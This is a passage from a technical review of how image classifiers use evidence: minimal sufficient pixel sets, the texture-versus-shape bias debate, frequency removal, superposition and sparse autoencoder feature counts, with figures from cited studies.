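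The patches in a set don't have to be adjacent, so the method suits features in separate places better than a sliding square does. On handwritten fours, for example, Carter and colleagues found that one kind of network needed only a few connected strokes, while another needed pixels from all over the digit.

### What separate sets prove

Suppose an experimenter runs the search on the cat and accepts any set that keeps at least 90% of the full score.

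| Network | Sufficient sets |
|---|---|
| Fur alone | Four sets of three fur patches |
| Fur or ears | The ear patch by itself, and three sets of three fur patches |
| Mostly fur | Four sets of three fur patches |
| Fur and ears together | The ear patch with two other fur patches |
| Ears alone | The ear patch by itself |

If two sufficient sets have no patch in common, the network does not need any single patch, because at least one of the sets doesn't contain it and still produces the answer. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) proves a related result for monotonic classifiers, meaning that a classifier that gives the answer keeps giving it as more of the picture is uncovered. In these classifiers, every set whose removal changes the answer overlaps with every sufficient set. If there are four sufficient sets that don't overlap, an experimenter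 must therefore cover at least four patches to change the answer. (For the "fur alone" network, the experimenter must cover ten.) Real networks are not always monotonic, because a newly visible patch can favour another label.

Separate sets can contain the same feature. The four sets for the "fur alone" network all show the same fur, so they are evidence for only one feature. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, give the extreme example of a classifier that checks whether at least half of an image's pixels are green. In an all-green image of 16 pixels, any eight pixels form a minimal sufficient set. There are 12,870 such sets, at most two of which can be separate from each other, but the classifier uses only one feature.

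To count features, the experimenter has to examine what the sufficient sets contain. Chockler and colleagues show a photograph that a ResNet-50 labelled "tennis racket". Two of its sufficient sets included part of the racket, and the network gave the label a probability of about 0.23 for each. A third contained part of the player's shorts, and the probability was 0.25. So either the racket or something about the shorts can lead to the label, but the shorts may have made no difference in the full photograph, where the racket was also visible.

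This is easier with text. Carter and colleagues trained networks to predict the aroma ratings in beer reviews, then grouped the sufficient sets from many reviews by their words. One group contained general praise such as "amazing" and "wonderful", another contained fruits such as mango and pineapple, and a third mentioned crème brûlée. A reader still has to decide whether these are three features or one, "words that go with a pleasant smell".

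Sufficient sets also can't show that a network ignores the rest of the picture when it is visible. The "fur alone" and "mostly fur" networks have the same sets in the table because the 90% threshold misses minor features, but covering the ears lowers the "mostly fur" network's score by 0.1.

### How many sets a photograph has

In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) searched for sufficient sets in the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, using VGGNet and a 7-by-7 grid. Their method, beam search, starts from the patches that a saliency map ranks highest. At each step it adds patches to the current sets and keeps only the best few, until the network's confidence on one of the sets reaches 90% of its confidence on the full image.

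They found that 80% of the images had a sufficient set of ten patches or fewer, about a fifth of the picture. With the widest search, 79% of the images had only one set if the sets could not share patches, and 18% had between two and four. (Elsewhere the paper gives two as the most common number, which contradicts the 79%.)

Knowing about the alternatives helped people predict the network's behaviour. Shitole and colleagues asked 60 students which of two partly covered pictures the network would score higher. Students who had a diagram of several sufficient sets and their parts averaged 8.6 correct answers out of 10. Those who had one of two kinds of ordinary saliency map averaged 5.3 or 5.4, barely better than guessing.

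The number of sets found depends heavily on the search and the threshold. Chockler and colleagues compared their search with Shitole and colleagues' on 3,923 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50. With a 90% threshold and no overlap allowed, their method found more than one set in 48% of the photographs, and the older method in 30%. When they dropped the threshold and required only that the set keep the network's top label, their method found more than one in 92%.

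A search can miss sets, so finding only one is weak evidence that the network has no alternative. The number of sets probably also depends on the kind of image. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, a 2026 paper that used a closely related search, no image had more than one set.

For many photographs, then, no single region is necessary for the network to keep its top label. This is evidence against the network's answer depending on one spot in the picture, but the answer could still depend on one texture.

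### Small sets that mean nothing to people

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) applied backward selection to individual pixels, using networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For images that the networks classified with at least 99% confidence, an average of less than 5% of the pixels was needed to keep that confidence.

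The researchers then kept the 5% of pixels that survived longest in each image and masked the rest. The table shows the results for one type of network, ResNet18.

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 95.2% |
| Full | Selected 5% of pixels | 94.8% |
| Full | Random 5% of pixels | 10.1% |
| Selected 5% of pixels | Selected 5% of pixels | 95.0% |
| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 51.3% |

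The network classified the selected pixels almost as accurately as the full images, and with slightly more confidence. Four people who tried to classify 100 of these sparse images were right only 19% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed an average of 9% of the pixels to reach 90% confidence, and many of them were near the edges of the picture. For a photograph of a pizza, these pixels mostly traced the plate and the table.

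Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns that networks can exploit, because a new network trained on them alone reached 95.0% accuracy on new images. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the first network's prediction determined which pixels stayed visible. Their positions could therefore reveal that prediction to the new network, just as a mask shaped like sunglasses can reveal the label.

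Another result supports this suspicion. When the researchers took pixels selected using one ResNet18 and gave them to a second ResNet18 trained on the full images, the second network's accuracy was only 25.8%. The researchers believe the two networks rely on different evidence, but the search may instead find pixels that happen to trigger one particular network when almost all the others are missing from the image.

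The experiment shows that very little of an image can be enough for the network to assign the label, but not that the network uses so little when it has the whole image. When the same researchers ran a faster search on the CIFAR-10 networks, they found sufficient sets in different places, with more pixels near the edges, so neither kind of set can have been the only usable evidence.

### Comparing architectures

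Kelly and colleagues compared the sizes of minimal sufficient sets in 15 networks, three from each of five families, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Their search tool, ReX, divides each photograph into four parts and tests every combination of them. It then subdivides the parts that keep the label and repeats the test. After 20 rounds with different random divisions, it ranks the pixels by their influence on the label and uncovers them in that order until the original label returns.

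The average set covered 5% to 8% of the picture for the ConvNeXt and EVA families, 10% to 16% for the ViT family, 13% to 14% for the ResNets and 23% to 25% for the Inception family. The sets also differed in location. The researchers measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is 0 when two sets share no pixels and 1 when they are identical. When they compared the best network from each family, the average overlap between each pair was only 0.14 to 0.30.

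Small sets suggest that a network can classify an image from little evidence, and Kelly and colleagues call the largest networks "myopic". But they point out that nearly every masked image is unlike anything in the training data, and that set size seems to indicate how well a network handles such images. An Inception network may need a quarter of the picture because masking disrupts it more, not because it normally uses more of the picture. They don't claim that a set contains the only relevant information, and they compared just one set per image even where others existed.

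Set size also doesn't reliably show whether a network has classified an image correctly. Kelly and colleagues found that misclassified images had larger sets, by about 2.6% of the picture, but Carter and colleagues had found the opposite on CIFAR-10. The two studies used different images, networks and definitions of sufficiency, any of which might explain the disagreement.

### Parts that add up and parts that replace each other

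*Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022) examined how the patches within a sufficient set work together. Jiang, Khorram and Li used beam search to find these sets for 5,000 ImageNet images and 13 networks, replacing the hidden patches with a blurred version of the image. They then removed patches from each sufficient set one at a time and counted the smaller sets for which the network kept at least half of its original confidence.

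If a network needs all the patches in a set together, removing one should make its confidence collapse, so there should be few such subsets. If each patch adds something, confidence should fall gradually, so there should be many. The researchers call the second pattern compositional. They call a network disjunctive if it needs only a few patches but accepts any of several combinations.

| Network | Sufficient sets per image | Patches per set | Subsets keeping half the confidence |
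|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (convolutional) | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2 (newer training method) | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T (convolutional, modern design) | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled from a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

The sets in this table can share patches, so there are many more of them than in the counts of separate sets. The transformers and ConvNeXt-T were the most compositional, while the ResNets and the distilled transformer were more disjunctive.

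The last column exaggerates some of the differences because larger sets have more subsets. A set of eight patches has 254 smaller ones, while a set of six has 62. Jiang, Khorram and Li's comparison of two versions of a modified ConvNeXt largely avoids this problem, because both versions had 9.3 sufficient sets per image, with about 6.5 patches each. They trained one version with layer normalisation, which rescales the activations of all channels (the outputs of different learned filters) together, and the other with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel separately. The subset count was 3,090 with layer normalisation and 673 with batch normalisation. With batch normalisation, a few channels had much larger activations than the rest, which may be why losing one patch did more damage.

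This is good evidence that a design choice affects how a network combines regions, even when it hardly affects accuracy (81.3% and 80.8% here). The counts depend on the mask, though. When the researchers used grey instead of a blur, the count fell from 7,268 to 1,374 for Swin-T and from 5,360 to 769 for ConvNeXt-T. Both were still well above ResNet50's 234. The order of set sizes changed with the mask, as Swin-T needed more patches than ResNet50 with the blur but fewer with grey.

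Both patterns count against reliance on a single region. In a disjunctive network, one combination of patches can replace another that is missing, like the features of the max network. In a compositional network, many patches contribute at once, like the features of the weighted network, so losing one lowers the confidence only a little. However, a network that responds only to fur could show either pattern. It would be disjunctive if any three patches of fur were enough, and compositional if every patch of fur added to the response.

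## Changing a texture or a shape across the whole image

To test whether a network uses a cat's fur or its outline, an experimenter has to change one throughout the image and leave the other as intact as possible, because no mask can separate the two. The table lists the usual ways to do this, the unintended damage each one does, and a way to check for that damage.

| Change | Target | Accidental damage | Check |
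|---|---|---|---|
| Style transfer | Replaces the texture | Can hide the outline, and brings colours and small shapes along with the new texture | Ask people to name both the shape and the texture |
| Shuffling tiles | Breaks up the shape | Cuts through parts and adds straight edges | Draw the same edges on an unshuffled picture |
| Smoothing | Weakens the texture | Softens outlines and erases small parts | Measure how well the edges survive |
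| Greyscale | Removes colour | Merges areas that differ in colour but not in brightness | Swap the red, green and blue channels instead |
| Removing frequencies | Removes patterns with a certain spacing | Softens outlines and adds ripples | Remove equally strong patterns with another spacing |
| Removing wavelet components | Removes detail of a certain size in a chosen area | Removes edges of the same size | Repeat it on an area that has edges but no texture |

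### A cat with an elephant's skin

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, which combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, applies the same small filters at every position in a picture.) The experiment used style transfer, which adjusts an image until a trained network's activations match two targets. The activations at each location must resemble those for one photograph, such as a picture of a cat. Certain statistics of the activations, averaged over all locations, must resemble those for a second picture, such as a close-up of elephant skin. These averages contain no information about position, so the result is roughly a cat with elephant skin.

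The researchers made 1,280 images from 160 photographs of objects and 48 textures, using only pictures that all four of their networks had classified correctly. Ten people and the four networks then sorted the images into 16 categories. The table includes only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
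| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Tests with simpler images had also suggested that the networks relied on texture. The networks were much worse than people at recognising black silhouettes, and worse still with drawings of an object's edges. But these images look nothing like the training photographs, and that alone could explain the failures. Stylised images look more natural. When the researchers used silhouettes filled with textures instead of stylised images, the networks' preference for texture was weaker.

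To find out why networks preferred texture, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified by shape in 81% of the conflicts between shape and texture, compared with 22% for the same design trained on ordinary ImageNet. They concluded that the preference came from the training data rather than the network's design, and suggested that a CNN has little reason to learn much else if textures are sufficient.

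The experiment doesn't show that training stopped at a few features, as this argument claims. A network that used only texture would match the shape label only by luck, and 22% is probably more than luck would produce. The scores for one example also suggest that ResNet-50 used more than texture. It gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 81.4% for a close-up of the skin but only 63.9% for the cat with that skin. The cat's shape may have lowered the elephant score without coming close to changing the top label, though the drop could also come from style transfer, which changes the skin somewhat.

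### Classifying from small patches

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) had already provided evidence that a classifier could do well on ImageNet without any outlines. Its networks, called BagNets, score each small patch of a picture separately and average the scores, so the arrangement of the patches makes no difference. With patches 33 pixels wide, in pictures 224 pixels wide, the correct label was among the five highest-scoring ones for 87.6% of images. With 17-pixel patches the figure was 80.5%, about the same as for AlexNet.

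However, a small patch can contain more than texture. The patches that gave BagNets the strongest evidence for "flamingo" showed beaks. For the tench, a large fish, they often showed fingers, because people hold the fish up for the camera. Beaks and fingers have their own shapes, so the BagNet results show that a classifier can work without the overall outline, but not that it can work with texture alone.

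It is also unclear how closely ordinary networks resemble BagNets. Brendel and Bethge scrambled images with a method that keeps their texture statistics but destroys their overall shape, and VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. But the method matches statistics of a network's own activations, and it doesn't work for ResNets or DenseNets.

They also masked patches one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, masking several well-separated patches together lowers the score by the sum of the drops from masking each one alone. The same was nearly true of VGG-16 when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart. It was less true of deeper and more accurate networks, which suggests they combine distant parts of the image in ways a BagNet cannot.

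### What is wrong with the stylised images

Burgert and colleagues argue that the stylised images exaggerate the networks' preference for texture. The new texture covers the background as well as the object, so it appears in more places than the shape does. It also includes colours and pieces of contour, so a network that picks the "texture" label may be responding to a small shape.

They suspect the human results have the opposite bias. Participants answered by clicking icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have steered them towards shape. Geirhos and colleagues had run a control in which they told people to ignore the shapes and name the textures, and people still mostly chose the shape. But if the icons stayed the same, that control doesn't rule out an effect of the icons.

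Many of the images are hard to interpret. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, 22 people tried to name both the shape and the texture of the stylised images. They named the shape correctly 78% of the time, but the texture only 42% of the time. They also agreed with each other fairly well about the shapes but poorly about the textures. So people may prefer shape partly because they can't identify some of the textures.

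The result also depends on how the answers are scored. The original test considers only 16 categories, although the networks choose among a thousand labels. With all the labels allowed, a group of ImageNet networks gave the shape label for an average of 4% of the images and the texture label for 21%. With only the 16 categories allowed, the averages were 20% and 30%. Shortening the list therefore raised shape's share of the matching answers from 16% to 40%.

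Reporting only that share also hides how often the network names either feature. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same share as one that names them in 80% and 20%. But the first network hardly responds to either feature, and we don't know what it responded to in the other 90% of images.

### Preference and reliance

Even perfect stylised images would measure only a network's preference, meaning which feature it follows when two features indicate different classes. Burgert and colleagues wanted to measure reliance, meaning how much accuracy the network loses without a feature. An invented example shows how the two measures can give opposite results.

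Suppose, on ordinary photographs, the shape adds 3 points to the score for the correct label and the texture adds 2. The highest-scoring wrong label gets between 0 and 5 points, with all values equally likely.

| Photograph | Score for the correct label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5 | 100% |
| Without texture | 3 | 60% |
| Without shape | 2 | 40% |

Suppose the experimenter makes stylised images in which the shape is still worth 3 points. In eight out of ten, the texture also fills the background and is worth 4 points. In the other two, the texture is faint and is worth 2. If no third label interferes, the network follows texture in 80% of the conflicts, even though it loses more accuracy without shape than without texture.

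The conflict test correctly shows that texture wins in those images, but it doesn't measure how much the network depends on texture in ordinary photographs. As with the weighted network, a feature that loses every conflict can still affect the score.

### Weakening one feature at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured reliance by weakening one feature across the whole image and recording how much accuracy remained. They cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt global shape, the overall arrangement of the object. A 6 by 6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, also disrupted local shape, such as the form of a part. To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths surfaces but blurs strong edges very little. They removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale.

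The texture and shape changes were checked on 800 photographs. The texture score combines local variation in brightness with the amount of fine detail. The shape score compares the edges before and after the change. A score of 1 means nothing was lost.

| Change | Texture left | Shape left |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Box blur | 0.19 | 0.36 |
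| Shuffled tiles, 6 by 6 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Rotated tiles, 6 by 6 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

Stronger smoothing removes more texture but damages the edges as well, which is why the researchers chose the bilateral filter.

They then tested 20 people and 12 networks on 800 photographs from 16 categories. A ResNet50 had classified most of the photographs with high confidence. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose its category from a list of words instead of icons. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained.

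| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

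Disrupting local shape reduced performance far more than any other change did, both for every network and for people. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. Better training greatly reduced this reliance in ResNet50, and CLIP's results were the closest to people's.

The pattern held for 88% of the thousand ImageNet classes, which depended more on local shape than on texture. Exceptions included zebras, corn and guacamole, for which local shape mattered unusually little. ResNet50s trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture. A general statement about what networks rely on is therefore likely to be wrong for some data.

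### How far the suppression results can be trusted

The bilateral filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape, so the two methods did not remove equal amounts. If we swap the values in the invented network, texture is worth 3 points and shape 2. Filtering out half of the texture then lowers the correct label's score to 3.5 and accuracy to 70%, while shuffling away four fifths of the shape lowers them to 3.4 and 68%. The network seems to rely slightly more on shape, even though texture contributes more to its score.

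Unequal doses might not explain a gap as large as 80% against 28%. Gaussian blur, which removes more texture, also gave broadly similar results when Burgert and colleagues compared data from different fields. But the two scores do not measure doses on a common scale. The shape score compares edges at the same position before and after, so an ear that moves intact to another corner counts as lost. Both texture measures stop at 1, so they cannot reflect the extra detail that the new seams add.

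The seams matter. As a control, Burgert and colleagues copied the seams from a shuffled picture, each two pixels wide, onto the unshuffled one.

| Network | Grid | Accuracy kept, seams only | Accuracy kept, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, basic training | 4 by 4 | 81% | 55% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 8 by 8 | 54% | 7% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 4 by 4 | 87% | 84% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 8 by 8 | 55% | 34% |
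| ConvNeXtV2 | 8 by 8 | 91% | 35% |

Shuffling always did more damage than the seams, so seams can't explain the whole effect. They do seem to explain a good part of it, especially for the ResNet50 with modern training on the 4 by 4 grid, where they alone cost 13 points out of 16. (The lines also interrupt contours a little, so some of this loss may be a real effect of shape.)

Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, avoided seams by scrambling activations instead of pixels. They trained a base network that, like a BagNet, responds only to small regions. They then passed its activations, either in their proper places or in a fixed scrambled order, to a second network that could combine distant regions. Because the activations were computed before the scrambling, the procedure rearranged the parts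 without cutting through any of them.

For sketches, which have no texture, adding the second network improved accuracy a lot when the base network's regions were small, and scrambling removed much of the benefit. For animal photographs and ImageNet, the benefit was smaller, and scrambling removed all of it. So convolutional networks can use the arrangement of parts, but the arrangement helps them much less on photographs. When Farahat and colleagues scrambled the activations only at test time, the damage was again severe for sketches and fairly mild for the animals. The effect also varied between ImageNet classes.

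### What the two sides disagree about

The dispute is narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues compared texture with an object's global shape, and on that comparison the two groups' results are fairly close. Burgert and colleagues' ResNet50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy with weaker texture and 83% with global shape disrupted. Both groups also think training can change what a network relies on, so neither considers the bias a fixed property of convolutional networks.

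The two groups disagree mainly about how to classify small structures. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, and accept that it can contain small shapes. For example, they count a picture of many bottles side by side as a bottle texture. Burgert and colleagues would count the form of each bottle as local shape, and they suggest that the networks were responding to local shape in the stylised images. The BagNets' use of beaks and fingers fits that suggestion well. It seems safest to say that the older networks depended heavily on small local structures, whether these are called texture or shape.

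Every network in the table lost accuracy when the researchers weakened any one of shape, texture or colour. If each change affected only its target, none of the networks used just one of the three. Removing colour probably disturbs the other features least, since greyscale leaves most edges and surface patterns in place. With basic training, ResNet50 lost 8% of its accuracy in greyscale, so colour must have decided some of its answers, unless the loss came from differently coloured areas turning the same grey or from unfamiliarity with grey pictures. EfficientNet lost only 1%, though accuracy doesn't reflect score changes too small to change an answer.

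Burgert and colleagues also weakened two features at once, in networks trained on ImageNet and then adapted to other datasets. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower with only texture and close to chance with only colour. These results measure how useful each feature is on its own. Colour can still contribute when the other features are present, since ResNet50 lost accuracy without it.

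### Testing shape and texture in separate images

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* proposes testing shape and texture separately instead of putting them in conflict. Images for ten classes with distinctive shapes, such as clocks and hourglasses, contain only white contours on black. Images for ten classes with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberries and brain coral, contain only rearranged patches from inside the object. People named the class correctly 99% of the time from contours and 87% of the time from textures.

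The networks choose from the full list of labels, and the score for each image is 1 divided by the rank of the correct label. The score is 1 if the correct label ranks first, ½ if it ranks second and 0.01 if it ranks hundredth. Averaging these scores separately for shape and texture shows how well a network can use each, unlike a ratio between the two.

The difference matters for adversarial training, which makes networks robust to tiny harmful changes in the pixels. On the stylised images, adversarial training seemed to produce a strong preference for shape, but on the separate images it did not make networks better at using shape or texture. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the stylised images and 0.49 on the separate images, where 0.5 means no preference.

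The same researchers applied Burgert and colleagues' measure to networks trained in ways designed to encourage the use of shape, and it showed no consistent shift towards shape. They count this against the measure, but this objection holds only if the training worked as intended, which is part of what such a measure is used to test.

On average, the top label chosen by convolutional networks was correct for 46% of the contour images and 63% of the texture images. With so many labels to choose from, this is far above chance, so these networks can classify some things by contours alone and others by texture alone. That is good evidence against the idea that a whole network learns only one kind of feature. It is weaker evidence about any single class, because the contour and texture images show different classes. A network could recognise clocks only by their contours and strawberries only by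 their texture.

### Removing frequencies

Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark with different spacings, directions and strengths. The Fourier transform calculates the strength of each wave. A wave's spatial frequency is the number of times it repeats across the image, so vertical stripes 14 pixels apart in an image 224 pixels wide have a frequency of 16. Removing that wave and adding up the rest weakens the stripes across the whole image.

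In practice the experimenter has to remove more than one wave, because stripes with sharp edges also contain frequencies of 32, 48 and so on, and stripes that cover only a zebra's body spread into the frequencies on either side of 16. The zebra's outline contains waves of nearly every frequency, so removing a band also softens the outline and leaves faint ripples beside it. If removing an equally strong band without any of the stripes lowers the score just as much, the first drop probably has little to do with stripes.

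Wavelets allow a more local change. A wavelet is a short wave confined to one area, so each component has a position as well as a size and a direction. An experimenter can weaken fine detail on the zebra's body without changing the grass. But the edge of the body is also fine detail, and keeping the components that preserve the outline also preserves a strip of the coat.

*What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) reports tests in which networks classified pictures from very few frequencies. The researchers ranked the frequencies by their importance for each of ten ImageNet classes and kept only the top 1%, 5% or 10%. They then looked for what they call frequency shortcuts, where the network still recognised most of a class's pictures but also assigned many others to that class.

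With the top 10% of frequencies, all but one of the networks had such a shortcut for container ships. A ResNet18 trained with stylised images had shortcuts for Siamese cats, oxen and golden retrievers. So training that makes texture less useful doesn't guarantee that a network will need an animal's whole shape.

The wrong answers are hard to interpret. A few waves may be enough to produce "container ship" whatever the picture originally showed, or the network may give this label to any heavily filtered picture. Repeating the test with the frequencies that matter for a different class would help to separate these explanations, because the ship answers should disappear if the ship frequencies caused them.

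Like a small set of pixels, a few frequencies can be sufficient for a classification even if the network also uses others in an intact photograph. To test for exclusive use, an experimenter could keep the ship frequencies, replace all the others with those from photographs of different classes, and compare the raw scores, then repeat this with the ship frequencies removed. If the network relied only on the ship frequencies, its score for "container ship" would not depend on which photograph supplied the other frequencies, whether the ship frequencies were kept or removed.

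## How many features a network learns

The first half of the claim is that a network learns only a few features. Shuffling tiles or removing frequencies shows which changes affect a network's answer, but not how many features the network has learned, because it can represent features that hardly affect its answer.

A layer can represent more features than it has neurons, because a feature doesn't need a neuron of its own. The last hidden layer of a ResNet-50, for example, has 2,048 neurons but could represent more than 2,048 features.

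### More features than neurons

A layer can represent a feature as a direction in the space of its activations. With two units, this space is a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles. In superposition, a layer stores features along overlapping directions, so it can represent more features than it has units.

Shi and colleagues give an example with three features in two dimensions. We can call the features fur, feathers and scales. Their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The layer's activations are the sum of the directions of the features present. The readout for each feature is the dot product of the activations and that feature's direction, passed through a ReLU.

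| Features present | Activations | Fur reading | Feathers reading | Scales reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fur | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fur and feathers | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only fur is present, the overlap gives feathers and scales a reading of −0.5 each, and the ReLU turns both into 0, so the readings are exact. When two features are present, both of their readings are half what they should be. When all three are present, the activations are the same as for an empty picture, so no method can recover the features.

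How well this works therefore depends on how often the features occur together. If three features each appear independently in 1 picture out of 100, two or more appear together in about 3 pictures out of 10,000. That rises to half of the pictures if each feature appears in half of them.

Larger layers follow the same pattern. Shi and colleagues review theorems on how wide a layer must be for a single linear map to read every feature to a fixed accuracy. The required width grows roughly with the square of the number of features present at once, but only with the logarithm of the total number. A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activations can work with a width roughly proportional to the number present at once. The number of neurons therefore limits how many features can appear in one picture far more tightly than it limits how many the network can store.

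Computing features is harder than storing them. One theorem covers networks in which each output combines a pair of features and is 1 only if both are present. A network with fixed precision and a fixed number of layers of width *m* can perform every task of this kind only if the number of outputs is at most on the order of *m*²/log *m*. For wide layers, this limit is much larger than *m*.

A network may not learn every feature it has room to represent. In small artificial models, training gives some features their own dimension, makes others share dimensions, and drops the rest. Which of these happens to a feature depends on how rare it is and how much it matters to the loss.

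The number of features a network learns also depends on the loss function, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found in an experiment described by Shi and colleagues. They trained a network with 50 hidden units to compute the ReLU of each of 100 rarely active inputs. With squared error as the loss, the network handled half of the inputs and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it handled all 100 with similar accuracy, using five to seven units for each, although its outputs were somewhat too small. The limit of 50 therefore came from the squared-error loss rather than from the number of units.

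There is less evidence about networks trained on ordinary data. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is weak evidence of superposition, because two features at right angles also produce such neurons if their directions are rotated 45 degrees from the neurons' axes. Shi and colleagues found no trained network for which anyone had measured how many features from a stated list a decoder can recover per dimension of a layer. So the neuron count isn't a general upper limit on the number of features, but how far ordinary networks exceed it is unknown.

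### What a dictionary counts

To find features without naming them first, researchers often fit a sparse dictionary to a network's activations. The most common kind is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that works as follows:

1. Collect the activations *h* of one layer for many inputs.
2. Compute a longer list of numbers, *z* = σ(*Uh* + *b*), where σ is a function such as the ReLU that sets many entries to zero.
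3. Reconstruct the activations as *Dz* + *c*.
4. Adjust *U*, *b*, *D* and *c* to reduce the squared reconstruction error, while penalising or limiting the number or size of the nonzero entries in *z*.

Each column of *D* is a direction that might correspond to a feature, and the matching entry of *z*, called a latent, measures how strongly that direction is present. The researcher chooses the number of columns before fitting. A dictionary with 16,000 columns therefore returns up to 16,000 candidate features, regardless of how many features the network has learned.

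The fitting procedure also doesn't reliably leave surplus latents unused. In one test that Shi and colleagues describe, the data came from two overlapping clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so there were only two true features. Over a wide range of sparsity penalties, a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents still had a lower total of reconstruction error and penalty than the best dictionary with two. Something similar seems to happen in language models. In GPT-2 small, a feature with only two possible values, the order of two names in a sentence, was spread over at least ten latents.

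Dictionaries can also miss features or merge them. In a dictionary for the language model Gemma-2-2B, one latent activated on words beginning with S but not on "short", because a latent specific to that word activated instead. When a dictionary has fewer latents than there are features, it tends to combine features that often occur together.

A dictionary can reproduce much of the variation in a network's activations and still miss most of the true directions. In another test with artificial data, there were 3,200 true directions in 100 dimensions, and each dictionary had the same number of latents. Two common designs reproduced about 67% of the variation but closely matched only three of the true directions. A third design recovered 99.9% of them, so the result depends heavily on the method.

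Gemma Scope, which presents a collection of over 400 dictionaries, therefore warns that 30 million latents would not show that a model has 30 million features. The directions themselves aren't arbitrary, though. When researchers fitted two dictionaries of the same size from different random starting points, 94% of the latents in the first had a similar counterpart in the second. Dictionaries are still useful for finding and comparing features.

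### Ten thousand features in one ResNet50

In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues fitted a dictionary of 10,000 features to the last hidden layer of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. They chose that number, about five times the number of neurons, so it isn't evidence that the network learned 10,000 features. The study is more informative about which features a network learns and when.

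They measured a feature's complexity by how early in the network a linear probe can read it. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how much the layer's activations improve the probe's prediction of the feature, a quantity *I*ℓ. The complexity is

*K* = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ *I*ℓ,

averaged over *n* layers. Suppose *I*ℓ is 1 for a perfect reading and 0 for a useless one, and there are ten layers. A feature that a probe can read at every layer then has a complexity of 0, and a feature that it can read only at the last has a complexity of 0.9. The measure assumes that each layer presents a feature as clearly as it can to a linear probe. Where this is false, the feature seems more complex than it is.

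Fel and colleagues sorted the features into 150 clusters and examined 30 of the clusters. The simplest features responded to the colours of sky and sea, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. Many features of medium complexity related to people. ImageNet has no class for people in general, but people can still help to predict a label. For example, fingers holding a fish help to predict the label "tench". The most complex features included ones for ears, curves, insect legs and whiskers.

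Simple features dominated early in training, and complex ones emerged gradually. The complex features tended to contribute less to the network's decisions, while the important ones became readable at earlier layers as training went on. This fits the idea that networks favour simple features. But the network went on to learn whiskers and insect legs after colours, which counts against the stronger idea that networks stop learning once they have a few features. However, the later features may have helped with pictures that the simple ones couldn't classify, so the study doesn't show that networks learn complex features when simple ones are enough.

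### Twenty networks compared

Networks that differ only in their starting weights can learn different features. Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2024), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, compared 20 ResNet18 networks trained on random subsets of 45,000 images from CIFAR-10. They treated the principal components of each network's last-layer activations, the directions in which those activations varied most, as its features. They counted components from different networks as the same feature if their values rose and fell together over the test images. They considered an image to contain a feature if its value along that component exceeded a threshold.

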